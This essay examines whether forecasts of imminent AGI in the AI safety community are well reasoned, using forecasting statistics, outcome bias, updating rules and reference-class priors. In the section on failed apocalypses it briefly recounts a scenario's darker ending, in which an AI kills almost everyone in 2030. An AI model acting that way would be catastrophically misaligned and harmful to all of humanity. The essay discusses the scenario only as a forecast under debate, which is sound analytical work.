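# Are forecasts of imminent AGI well reasoned? Standards of evidence in the AI safety community

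## What is being forecast, and what is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. By most definitions, nobody has built it yet. Many people in AI safety, effective altruism and the rationalist community expect it within a few years. A good number of them expect superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, to follow soon after. Critics outside these circles, and some inside them, reply that the arguments are too weak to justify such confidence.

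Forecasters and sceptics mostly agree that AI is improving quickly. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic worked with Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites that proof as one reason nobody can dismiss the forecasts any more. Williams is a sceptic, but he states the view he doubts plainly. On this view, AI will within a few years do most of the work of building better AI, so that each advance speeds up the next, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans. These systems will remake the world very shortly after they arrive, whereas electricity took decades to change how people live.

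Williams points out that each of those claims combines a view about the direction of AI progress with a view about its speed and scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale, and he knows of none that is decisive.

### The people, and why a date matters to them

AI safety researchers work on keeping advanced AI systems under control and doing what people intend. Some work for the big AI companies and others for nonprofits. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many have concluded that AI is among the most important problems to work on. The rationalists formed a community around LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well, and were arguing about superintelligence there long before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

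In practice these are often the same people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, shows this overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander is probably the best-known rationalist blogger. Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, and Thomas Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, helped lead the university's AI safety group. *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) also lists Jonas Vollmer, a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic, as part of the team. When people this closely connected agree on a date, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers, because they have read and talked to one another.

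Dates matter to the AI safety community because they affect many decisions. A student who expects AGI in 2028 has little reason to start a five-year doctorate on how to make it safe. A funder with the same expectation should probably spend now instead of building a field slowly. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, published a long case for taking AGI by 2030 seriously. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need some money within three years, because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50% around then.

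However, people can act on an early date without believing in it. A comment on *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most people should concentrate on scenarios where AGI comes soon, because work on them has more leverage: fewer people have prepared for them, they are more dangerous, and a future that still resembles the present is easier to plan for. By this reasoning, somebody who gives early AGI a modest probability might still build a career around it. This is coherent, but it means that people's beliefs are hard to infer from their behaviour.

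The largest decision is whether to stop AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and therefore urge an industry-wide pause or slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

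### What a timeline is

A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive. A good one assigns probabilities to different dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that in 2021 he put the chance of arrival at a bit more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers later dates and the possibility that the milestone never arrives.

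The milestone in that forecast was *transformative AI*, AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This term is defined by AI's effects, while AGI is defined by its abilities, so either could arrive without the other. A company might have AGI for years before the economy looks very different, or a collection of narrower systems might transform the economy without any of them being AGI.

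Two summary numbers cause a lot of trouble. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks there's a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The *mode* is the single most likely date. Suppose that at the start of 2026 somebody holds the following (invented) view about AGI:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
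| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 15% | 19% |
| 2028 | 12% | 31% |
| 2029 | 9% | 40% |
| 2030 | 7% | 47% |
| 2031 | 5% | 52% |
| Later, or never | 48% in all, no single year above 5% | |

The forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2027, their median is 2031, and they think it 81% likely that 2027 will end without AGI. These figures are consistent because AGI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive any number of years later. The distribution therefore has a long tail of later dates, which makes the median later than the most likely year.

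Something like this happened with *AI 2027*. When the scenario came out in April 2025, 2027 was its authors' modal year, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander told readers at the time to think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The team had kept the year partly because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and partly because changing it would have been annoying. Around the turn of 2026, several newspapers compared the old mode with a newer figure based on median assumptions and reported the gap as a delay. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, objected to the comparison but admitted that it had never displayed its old medians very prominently. With 2027 in the title, it was also predictable that people would remember that year. The newspapers were right about the direction, since Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

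*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, but AGI will arrive at most once. Whether or not it arrives by the end of 2027, the outcome won't refute someone who gave it a 19% chance of doing so.

### Who expects what, as of late 2026

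Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his estimate earlier in the year was three to five years, though other outlets give different earlier figures. He sets a high bar for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

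Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, forecasts an easier milestone that he calls "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that he uses the term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. His "full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. In a December 2025 interview, Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

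On the dates alone the two men sound much alike. But Hassabis's Einstein test belongs near the top of Legg's scale, and if minimal AGI comes in 2028 and full AGI three to six years later, full AGI comes somewhere between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's window closes in late 2029. (Legg may have changed his mind since, of course.)

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind mainly because AI went so quickly from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems, and because he thinks AI research resembles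 the kind of mathematics AI is best at.

Two weeks later he hosted a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is too thin to justify high confidence.

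Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, is among the most alarmed. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Patel's summary of Christiano's position, which is that if nobody slows down, there is a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Christiano wants to pause work on better frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. Erdil thinks it's too early for a pause.

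The dates in these forecasts are barely comparable, because they refer to different milestones and different kinds of estimate. Legg gave 2028 with a probability, for a fairly modest milestone. Hassabis gave a window, 2028 or 2029, for a demanding milestone and attached no probability. Patel's 2030 is an outer limit. Erdil's 2040 is a median for full automation, which on an ordinary reading includes manual as well as desk work. Mowshowitz lists other things people mean by timelines, including the time until AI visibly affects the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

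The term AGI also has no settled definition. At the World Economic Forum, Benjamin Larsen leads a council on AGI whose working definition requires cognitive performance similar to a human's in a range of digital settings. Larsen said that today's chatbots already meet it to some degree. The safety organisation Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes a system that outperforms the most capable humans, works on its own for weeks and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. AGI is arguably already here by the council's definition, but it is a very open question by the second description.

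### Three separate questions

People who argue about these forecasts tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether AGI is near, which will become clear in time, provided people agree beforehand on what would count. The second is whether the arguments for expecting it soon are good, which depends on how strongly today's evidence supports the probabilities people state. The third is whether the community weighs arguments well, which means noticing weak ones, changing their minds at the right moment and giving outsiders' objections a fair hearing. A December 2025 charge of low standards was about this third question.

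Someone can easily answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Mowshowitz thinks the chance that AI takes over AI research in 2027 is not far under 50%, and he would be surprised if nothing close to it had happened by the end of 2028. Yet he is scathing about how people around him came to agree that it is near. Many of them shortened their timelines in November 2026, after METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reported from inside Anthropic that progress there had sped up. Mowshowitz asks what they had expected such a report to find, and says they should have shortened them months earlier. He also worries that some have now overshot and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

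In his record of his own forecasts, Lifland says that in 2021 he was discounting the views of AI safety people, on the grounds that the field attracts those who expect AGI early. By mid-2024 his median had moved earlier, to 2035. He doesn't remember exactly why, but he thinks it was partly because he had been "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines." The entry doesn't establish whether those people gave him good arguments or he was influenced just by being around them, and his 2035 forecast could turn out to be right or wrong in either case.

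The standard an argument has to meet also depends on its use: a case for AGI soon can be strong enough to justify preparing for it even if it is much too weak to justify expecting it. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree strongly about whether the evidence supports a probability above 50%, but they agree that even Erdil's 20% is high enough to require a serious plan.

Critics within effective altruism often switch between the questions. One commenter on the forum's copy of 80,000 Hours' article *The case for AGI by 2030* cited surveys in which the median forecast was many decades off. The commenter also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted something like AGI in two to three years and was still saying two to three years a year and eight months later, and gave Elon Musk's yearly promises of self-driving cars as a warning. The surveys bear on whether AGI is near, while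 the remarks about Amodei and Musk bear on how far to trust chief executives' predictions. Those remarks don't affect arguments that rest on other evidence.

When the article appeared in March 2025, many readers accused its author, Benjamin Todd, of buying into AI companies' hype. Todd (2026) revisits it in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and finds that his numbers for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low. This counts against readers who thought he was exaggerating the pace of progress. It counts much less against their judgment that the argument was weak, given what anybody could have known at the time.

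## Why a right answer does not prove good reasoning

AI did better in 2026 than Todd had predicted, but this does not prove that his argument was stronger than his readers thought. Psychologists call it *outcome bias* when people judge the quality of a decision or forecast by how things turned out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic experiments, which suggest that people do this even when they know they shouldn't.

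### Good decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. Each student rated both versions, with other cases in between. They were told to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was 8% both times. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70.

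The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but as a group they still showed the bias. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Twenty students is a tiny sample, but the result has been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap between ratings of the decision after success and after failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64.

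Another of the 1988 experiments is closer to choosing whom to believe about AGI. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate who draws cards on behalf of both of them, where a red card wins each of them $20. The classmate draws once from a "mystery deck" of unknown composition and then once from an ordinary deck. Switching decks makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck is short of red ones, but less sense after a red card. So a classmate who lost both draws had chosen better than one who won both. Yet 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them after two wins, and only 3 of 29 did after two losses.

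The outcome of a decision is sometimes fair evidence of how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey had to tell their subjects everything the decision maker knew, because otherwise a good result might have suggested that the decision maker had good private information. An employee of an AI company who predicts a breakthrough without giving reasons deserves some credit if it happens, since they may have had such information. But readers of a published argument already have its reasoning. They may learn from the outcome that a premise was true, but the outcome can't add support that the author never gave.

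### True beliefs held for bad reasons

Philosophers call being right by accident "epistemic luck". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes true beliefs that people reach through guesswork, wishful thinking or faulty logic. In one of its examples, a card player is asked to name the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck. He says the jack of hearts because he is fond of jacks, and he is right. Nearly everybody agrees that he didn't know. If 32 players had each named a different card, one of them would have been right. Many people have published dates for AGI, so one of them could also be right by luck.

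The philosopher Duncan Pritchard calls a true belief lucky if it would have been false in most similar situations where the person formed it in the same way. Suppose someone expects AGI by 2030 because all their friends do. If progress had stalled in 2026 and the friends had still expected AGI by 2030, this person would have too. If AGI does arrive by 2030, their belief will have been lucky in Pritchard's sense.

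Good reasons reduce this kind of luck but don't eliminate it. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a man believes a match will light because that brand has never failed him. The match is defective and friction could not have lit it, but a freak burst of radiation ignites it as he strikes it. He reasoned well, but his belief was true by luck. An AGI forecast could succeed in the same way. Suppose somebody argues that growth in computing power will produce AGI in 2029, but the growth stops in 2027 and an unrelated discovery produces AGI in 2029. The date would be right even though the argument was wrong. This is a good reason to check a forecast's intermediate steps as they fall due, as well as its final date.

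### Marking the method or marking the result

If results can mislead, the obvious alternative is to judge people on how they reason. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock say that managers often have to choose between holding people accountable for how they work (process accountability) and for the results (outcome accountability).

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist best known for his forecasting tournaments, has worried in particular about intelligence analysts. Governments ask them to predict things that may be unpredictable, then blame them for both false alarms and missed threats. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this back-and-forth "accountability ping-pong". They propose that the opposing political camps agree on measures of accuracy that both can trust.

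In a ten-month tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, researchers compared judging forecasters by their accuracy with judging them by their method. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to different rules. Some were judged only on accuracy and others only on method. Half of the method score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, the average forecast of the accuracy group scored 0.28 and that of the method group 0.33. The method group's written reasoning persuaded readers to change their own forecasts after 10.6% of viewings, against 8.2% for the accuracy group's, but the changes it prompted were no more accurate.

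People can evidently learn to write convincing rationales without forecasting better, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge forecasts by their arguments alone. This finding doesn't help much with AGI, though. The accuracy group had more than 130 questions to learn from, with regular feedback, while AGI forecasters get no feedback on their main question until it is too late to use it. Readers therefore have to judge them on their method.

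### What a single outcome can show

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 30%, and it happens. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, here 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters' models equally should now favour the first by 3 to 1, but someone who had favoured the second by 9 to 1 should still favour it by 3 to 1.

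Tournaments usually use the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the forecast and the result, where 1 stands for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. The forecaster who said 90% scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and the one who said 30% scores (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. (Some tournaments double these numbers, hence the scale up to 2.) As *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, explains, the attraction of such scores is that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. If the true belief is *p* and the stated forecast is *q*, the expected score is

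*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Exaggeration adds to the second term. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.21, and saying 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30. Only the first term remains when the forecaster reports the belief accurately, and for a single event near 50% it is large enough to hide most differences in skill.

Suppose one person puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 40%, another puts it at 5%, and 2027 ends without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.95, or about 0.63, so an observer who began by trusting them equally should now favour the sceptic by only 61% to 39%. Had AGI arrived, the ratio would have been 8 to 1 in favour of the person who said 40%. People who give early AGI a substantial but minority chance therefore lose a little credibility with each year that passes without it and stand to gain a lot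 if it comes. This is fair, but it means critics can't expect the end of 2027 to settle the argument if AGI hasn't arrived.

Telling skill from luck takes many questions. If two forecasters typically differ by 0.1 on questions that could go either way, luck shifts the difference between their Brier scores by about 0.1 on each question. Averaging over 100 questions cuts that to about 0.01, so their mean scores must differ by about 0.02 before anyone can be 95% confident that one is better. In a simulation on LessWrong, *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, even with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, the difference reached statistical significance less than half the time.

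A forecaster can be right without reasoning well, so Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend that organisers looking for talented forecasters start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. Even then, people who pick easy questions can get raw scores that overstate their skill. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by comparing each forecaster with others who answered the same question.

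The arrival of AGI is a single question, so one correct forecast of it is little evidence of good reasoning. Smaller questions, such as those about benchmark scores or AI companies' revenue, can provide some more evidence, but their outcomes tend to be correlated. If AI research speeds up, most of the optimistic forecasts will come true together. Twenty questions about AI in 2026 may therefore provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones. Forecasters who predict next year's benchmarks well may also still be bad at predicting AGI.

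### Dates that keep slipping

A common complaint is that AGI forecasters never have to admit a mistake because they keep moving the date. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post from late 2025, makes this complaint and compares the forecasts to Musk's promises about self-driving cars. It cites the revisions to *AI 2027* and the forecasting website Metaculus, where the forecast date for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. In a footnote, it extrapolates that slip to 2057, but acknowledges that the extrapolation is ridiculous. The post also grants that moving a date isn't wrong in itself, and that there is no easy way to tell a reasonable adjustment from the same mistake repeated.

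Suppose that AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. The median arrival date is then always about six and a half years away, so it moves back by a year for every year that passes without AGI, even though nobody has made a mistake.

Forecast dates can reasonably slip faster than that. For example, a forecaster at the start of 2025 might be unsure how hard AGI is and give even odds to a "fast" view, in which AGI has a 30% chance of arriving each year, and a "slow" view, in which it has a 3% chance. Then a year passes without AGI, and the forecaster learns nothing else.

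| | Start of 2025 | Start of 2026, no AGI yet |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the fast view | 50% | 42% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 52% | 43% |
| Year in which the median falls | 2030 | 2033 |

The median moves by three years. One of those years reflects the passage of time, and the other two reflect evidence. A year without AGI is more likely on the slow view (97%) than on the fast view (70%), so after such a year the forecaster gives the slow view more weight. If more years pass without AGI, the fast view keeps losing weight, and eventually the median moves by only one year per year. By the start of 2033 this forecaster's median would be 2053, close to the post's 2057. They would still be wrong to give 2053 as their median at the start of 2026, because that date assumes seven more years without AGI, which they consider only about 50% likely.

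The example reproduces the shift that the post complained about, so a three-year slip in one year doesn't prove bad forecasting. The example doesn't show that people on Metaculus reasoned this way, and 2025 had plenty of AI news besides the absence of AGI.

Complaints about slipping dates are also subject to a selection effect, because everyone who has watched the dates slip lives in a world where AGI hasn't arrived yet. If it had arrived in 2025, the expected date would have moved years earlier all at once, and nobody would be complaining about slippage.

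It is better to track the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030. In a sound forecast, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call such a series a *martingale*. Somebody who expects to say 35% next year whatever happens should therefore say 35% now. The forecaster in the table starts 2025 at 52%. They give a 16.5% chance that AGI arrives that year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and an 83.5% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 43%. The weighted average of the two is 52%.

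This lets readers check whether a revised forecast makes sense. The forecaster in the table should drop from 52% to 43% simply because a year has passed without AGI. If they drop to 30% instead, something that happened in 2025 must have lowered their estimate further, and they should be able to say what it was. If they still say 52% a year later, they have in effect become more optimistic, and they should be able to explain that too. Forecasters who leave their estimates unchanged attract much less criticism than those who push their dates back, but their position may need more explanation.

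### How much a forecast should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale rule into a test that can be applied without judging which forecasts were right. They measure the uncertainty of a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. If someone updates correctly, their expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When the question resolves, uncertainty falls to zero, so the total expected movement is the starting value of *p*(1 − *p*).

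The simplest example is a bet that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. The probability starts at 25%, so expected movement should be 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

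Here is an invented series for AGI by the end of 2030, from somebody who reacts strongly to each new model and each disappointment:

| Date | Stated chance | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 30% | |
| July 2025 | 50% | 0.0400 |
| January 2026 | 35% | 0.0225 |
| July 2026 | 60% | 0.0625 |
| December 2026 | 45% | 0.0225 |

The movement adds up to 0.1475, while uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.2475. This person has changed their mind a great deal and is less sure than when they began. At the start, they should have expected 0.21 of movement over the life of the question. Their forecasts have already moved 70% of that amount, and their current 45% implies another 0.2475 to come.

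Even a careful forecaster could have changed their estimate this much over two eventful years. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a rational forecaster's total movement on a question that starts at 30% will exceed about 2.5 at most 5% of the time. Reaching 2.5 would take about 40 swings of 25 percentage points each, so on a single question the test can identify only forecasters whose estimates move extremely erratically.

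Comparing how much forecasts move with how much their uncertainty falls works much better on large collections of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Pooling AGI forecasts this way would be less informative, because everybody is answering the same question and reacting to the same news.

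The test is also poor at detecting steady drift, the pattern that critics complain about. Somebody who goes from 50% to 25% in five equal steps has moved only 0.0125 while their uncertainty fell by 0.0625. They might be reacting too slowly to bad news, or they might be forecasting soundly while nothing happens. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he commits a gaffe before election day. His chances rise slightly each day he avoids one and would fall to zero if he committed one. The probability of AGI by a fixed date moves the other way, falling slightly each day AGI doesn't arrive and jumping to 100% if it does. Augenblick and Rabin prove that one series of tiny movements can never be enough to reject rationality, and they recommend other tests for steady drift.

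They also prove that if somebody reports only the expected value of a quantity, no sequence of reports is suspicious by itself, because big changes may be reasonable for a quantity that could vary enormously. A median date has the same defect, since it doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Critics who accuse forecasters of letting their dates slip usually rely on a list of these medians. To support the accusation, a critic would need the full distributions and an account of what the forecaster learned between forecasts.

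### What a reader can check beforehand

When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey advise reviewing it from the point of view of the person who made it, at the time. Anyone judging AGI forecasts today has only that point of view, because the outcome is not yet known.

Tournament researchers have looked for signs of forecasting skill that can be seen before the outcome is known, and Atanasov and Himmelstein review dozens of them. Scores that compare each person's forecast with the consensus of their peers are among the more promising, but they are not much use when the dispute is over whether the consensus is sound. Formal expertise, such as degrees and publications, is among the weakest signs. The tournament that marked people on their method also gives reason to distrust a general impression that somebody argues well, so it is safer to look for particular features of the argument.

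One test of a forecast's reasoning is whether its premises are explicit. The forecast in the first table depends on only three numbers: 30%, 3% and even odds between them. Anybody who disagrees can say which number is wrong and why. If a forecaster says only that AGI feels close, critics have no stated premise to dispute.

When a forecast's premises are explicit, readers can also change them and see how the forecast changes. If the forecaster gives the fast view a weight of 70% instead of 50%, the median moves from 2030 to 2028. At 30%, it moves to 2036. No experiment can measure this weight, yet varying it between 30% and 70% shifts the median by eight years, so "2030" was mostly a hunch about how hard AGI is. A forecast that barely moves under such changes deserves more trust, provided the author has varied the assumptions that people dispute.

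A model of AI progress should also reproduce past progress, preferably including years that its author didn't use to build it. This is a weak test, since several curves can fit the same data and then diverge. Still, a forecaster whose model fails it needs a very good explanation.

Forecasters also have to compare evidence with what rival explanations predict. Many employees of AI companies expect AGI soon. Suppose, using invented figures, that there's a 90% chance of observing this if AGI is near, and an 80% chance if it isn't, because the companies attract people who believe AGI is near. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, so the observation should barely change anyone's estimate. An author who mentions only the 90% makes the evidence sound much stronger than it is.

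Finally, forecasters can say in advance what would change their minds, and by how much. Mowshowitz asked this of people who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. Anyone who had written down in October what they expected METR to find could have checked in November whether the report surprised them.

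## Arguments from base rates and the burden of proof

The less likely a claim seems at the outset, the stronger the evidence for it has to be, a principle the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." Someone who gives a claim a 1 in 10 chance needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs a ratio of 999.

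*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* applies Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence to AGI. The critic suggests watching a video about intelligent aliens in which the science communicator Hank Green explains the maxim, and replacing "aliens" with "AGI". The critic complains that people in effective altruism accept arguments about AGI that wouldn't be good enough for an investment pitch.

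The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is well known in AI safety. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, an early introduction to machine superintelligence, lists it among the rules that sceptics live by and calls such rules only a beginning. People disagree about how extraordinary AGI would be. In the comments on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, one person put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade at far less than 1%. Another replied that supernatural claims conflict with known physics, whereas AGI doesn't. This second commenter supposed a 25% chance of AGI within a century, spread it evenly to get 2.5% per decade, and divided that by five to be cautious about the next decade. This gave 0.5%, though neither commenter had data for their numbers.

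The first commenter also pointed to the 1840s, when Charles Babbage had designed a mechanical computer and Ada Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The first general-purpose digital computer arrived a century later. Chappell answered that Lovelace could have been 99% sure of meeting an obstacle and still have thought her own decade more likely than most to bring rapid progress. He thinks the present is among the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence, whenever that comes. If so, the base rate for an average decade is the wrong starting point for a forecast about this one.

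### The record of failed apocalypses

A *base rate* is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. The critic with the alien video asks what the base rate is for millennialist views (beliefs that the present world will end) and suggests "0.00%".

Others make the comparison too. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, recalls that a thousand years ago, as Vikings overran England, the Archbishop of York told the English that the world was nearing its end. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, likens a conference on the dangers of AGI to a church service for someone else's faith. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, treats *AI 2027* as a doomsday forecast. He opens with the scenario's darker ending, in which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and pairs it with a comic song from 1959 about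 nuclear war.

The song is an awkward example for a sceptic, because nuclear war didn't come, yet few people conclude that the danger was imaginary. An unbroken run of failures is also the only record of extinction predictions that people could ever see, since nobody would survive a correct one. And most of the old prophets relied on scripture or omens, so their failures are evidence against those methods but little evidence against extrapolating from measurements.

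The comparison also treats two forecasts as one: that AGI will arrive soon, and that it will cause human extinction. Pinker mainly disputes the forecast of extinction, to which Scott Alexander has given a probability of between one in five and one in three. But AGI could arrive in 2029 without killing anyone, so a poor record for predictions of doom could be a good reason to doubt extinction without helping to predict when AGI will arrive.

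### Choosing a reference class

Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among them the *reference class problem*. Someone who classes AGI with apocalyptic prophecies will give it almost no chance. Someone who classes it with general-purpose technologies such as electricity will find its arrival unremarkable but expect its effects to spread slowly. Someone who treats it as a long-standing goal of a scientific field will give it a fair chance of success eventually and a small one in any particular year. Gilman (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, argues that society has no shared standard for what entitles anyone to make a claim about the future, and the disagreement over reference classes illustrates this problem.

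Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the most explicit attempt to deal with the problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). A *prior* is the probability somebody holds before looking at the specific evidence. Davidson wanted a prior for AGI that used a little background knowledge but nothing about how AI works. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

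Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors*, a visual guide to the report, sums up the model: each calendar year is a trial at building AGI, with the same chance of success every time, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year of failure is a reason to think it is lower. Davidson counts from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. If the first trial had a chance of 1 in *N*, and *n* years have since gone by without success, the chance of AGI within the next *k* years is

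*k* / (*k* + *n* + *N* − 1).

(This is for the rate of learning from failure that Davidson prefers.)

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for cases of complete ignorance that amounts to setting *N* at 2. After 70 years without AGI, counting 2026, the rule gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, that it will arrive in the next ten years.

Davidson thinks the estimate from Laplace's rule is far too high, because the rule also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial. If each month counts as a trial, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%. Ambitious research projects seldom succeed at once, so the starting probability should be much lower.

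To find out how much lower, Davidson looked at four reference classes. The first three columns below are his, and the last applies his formula to the ten years from 2027 to 2036.

| Reference class | What Davidson took from it | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious scientific field | 11 successes, with a median wait of 75 years | 1 in 300 (conservative) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
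| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten candidates, of which he expected fewer than one in two decades | Below 1 in 100 | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | Below 1 in 130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Yearly rate at which mathematicians settle them | About 1 in 170 | 4.0% |

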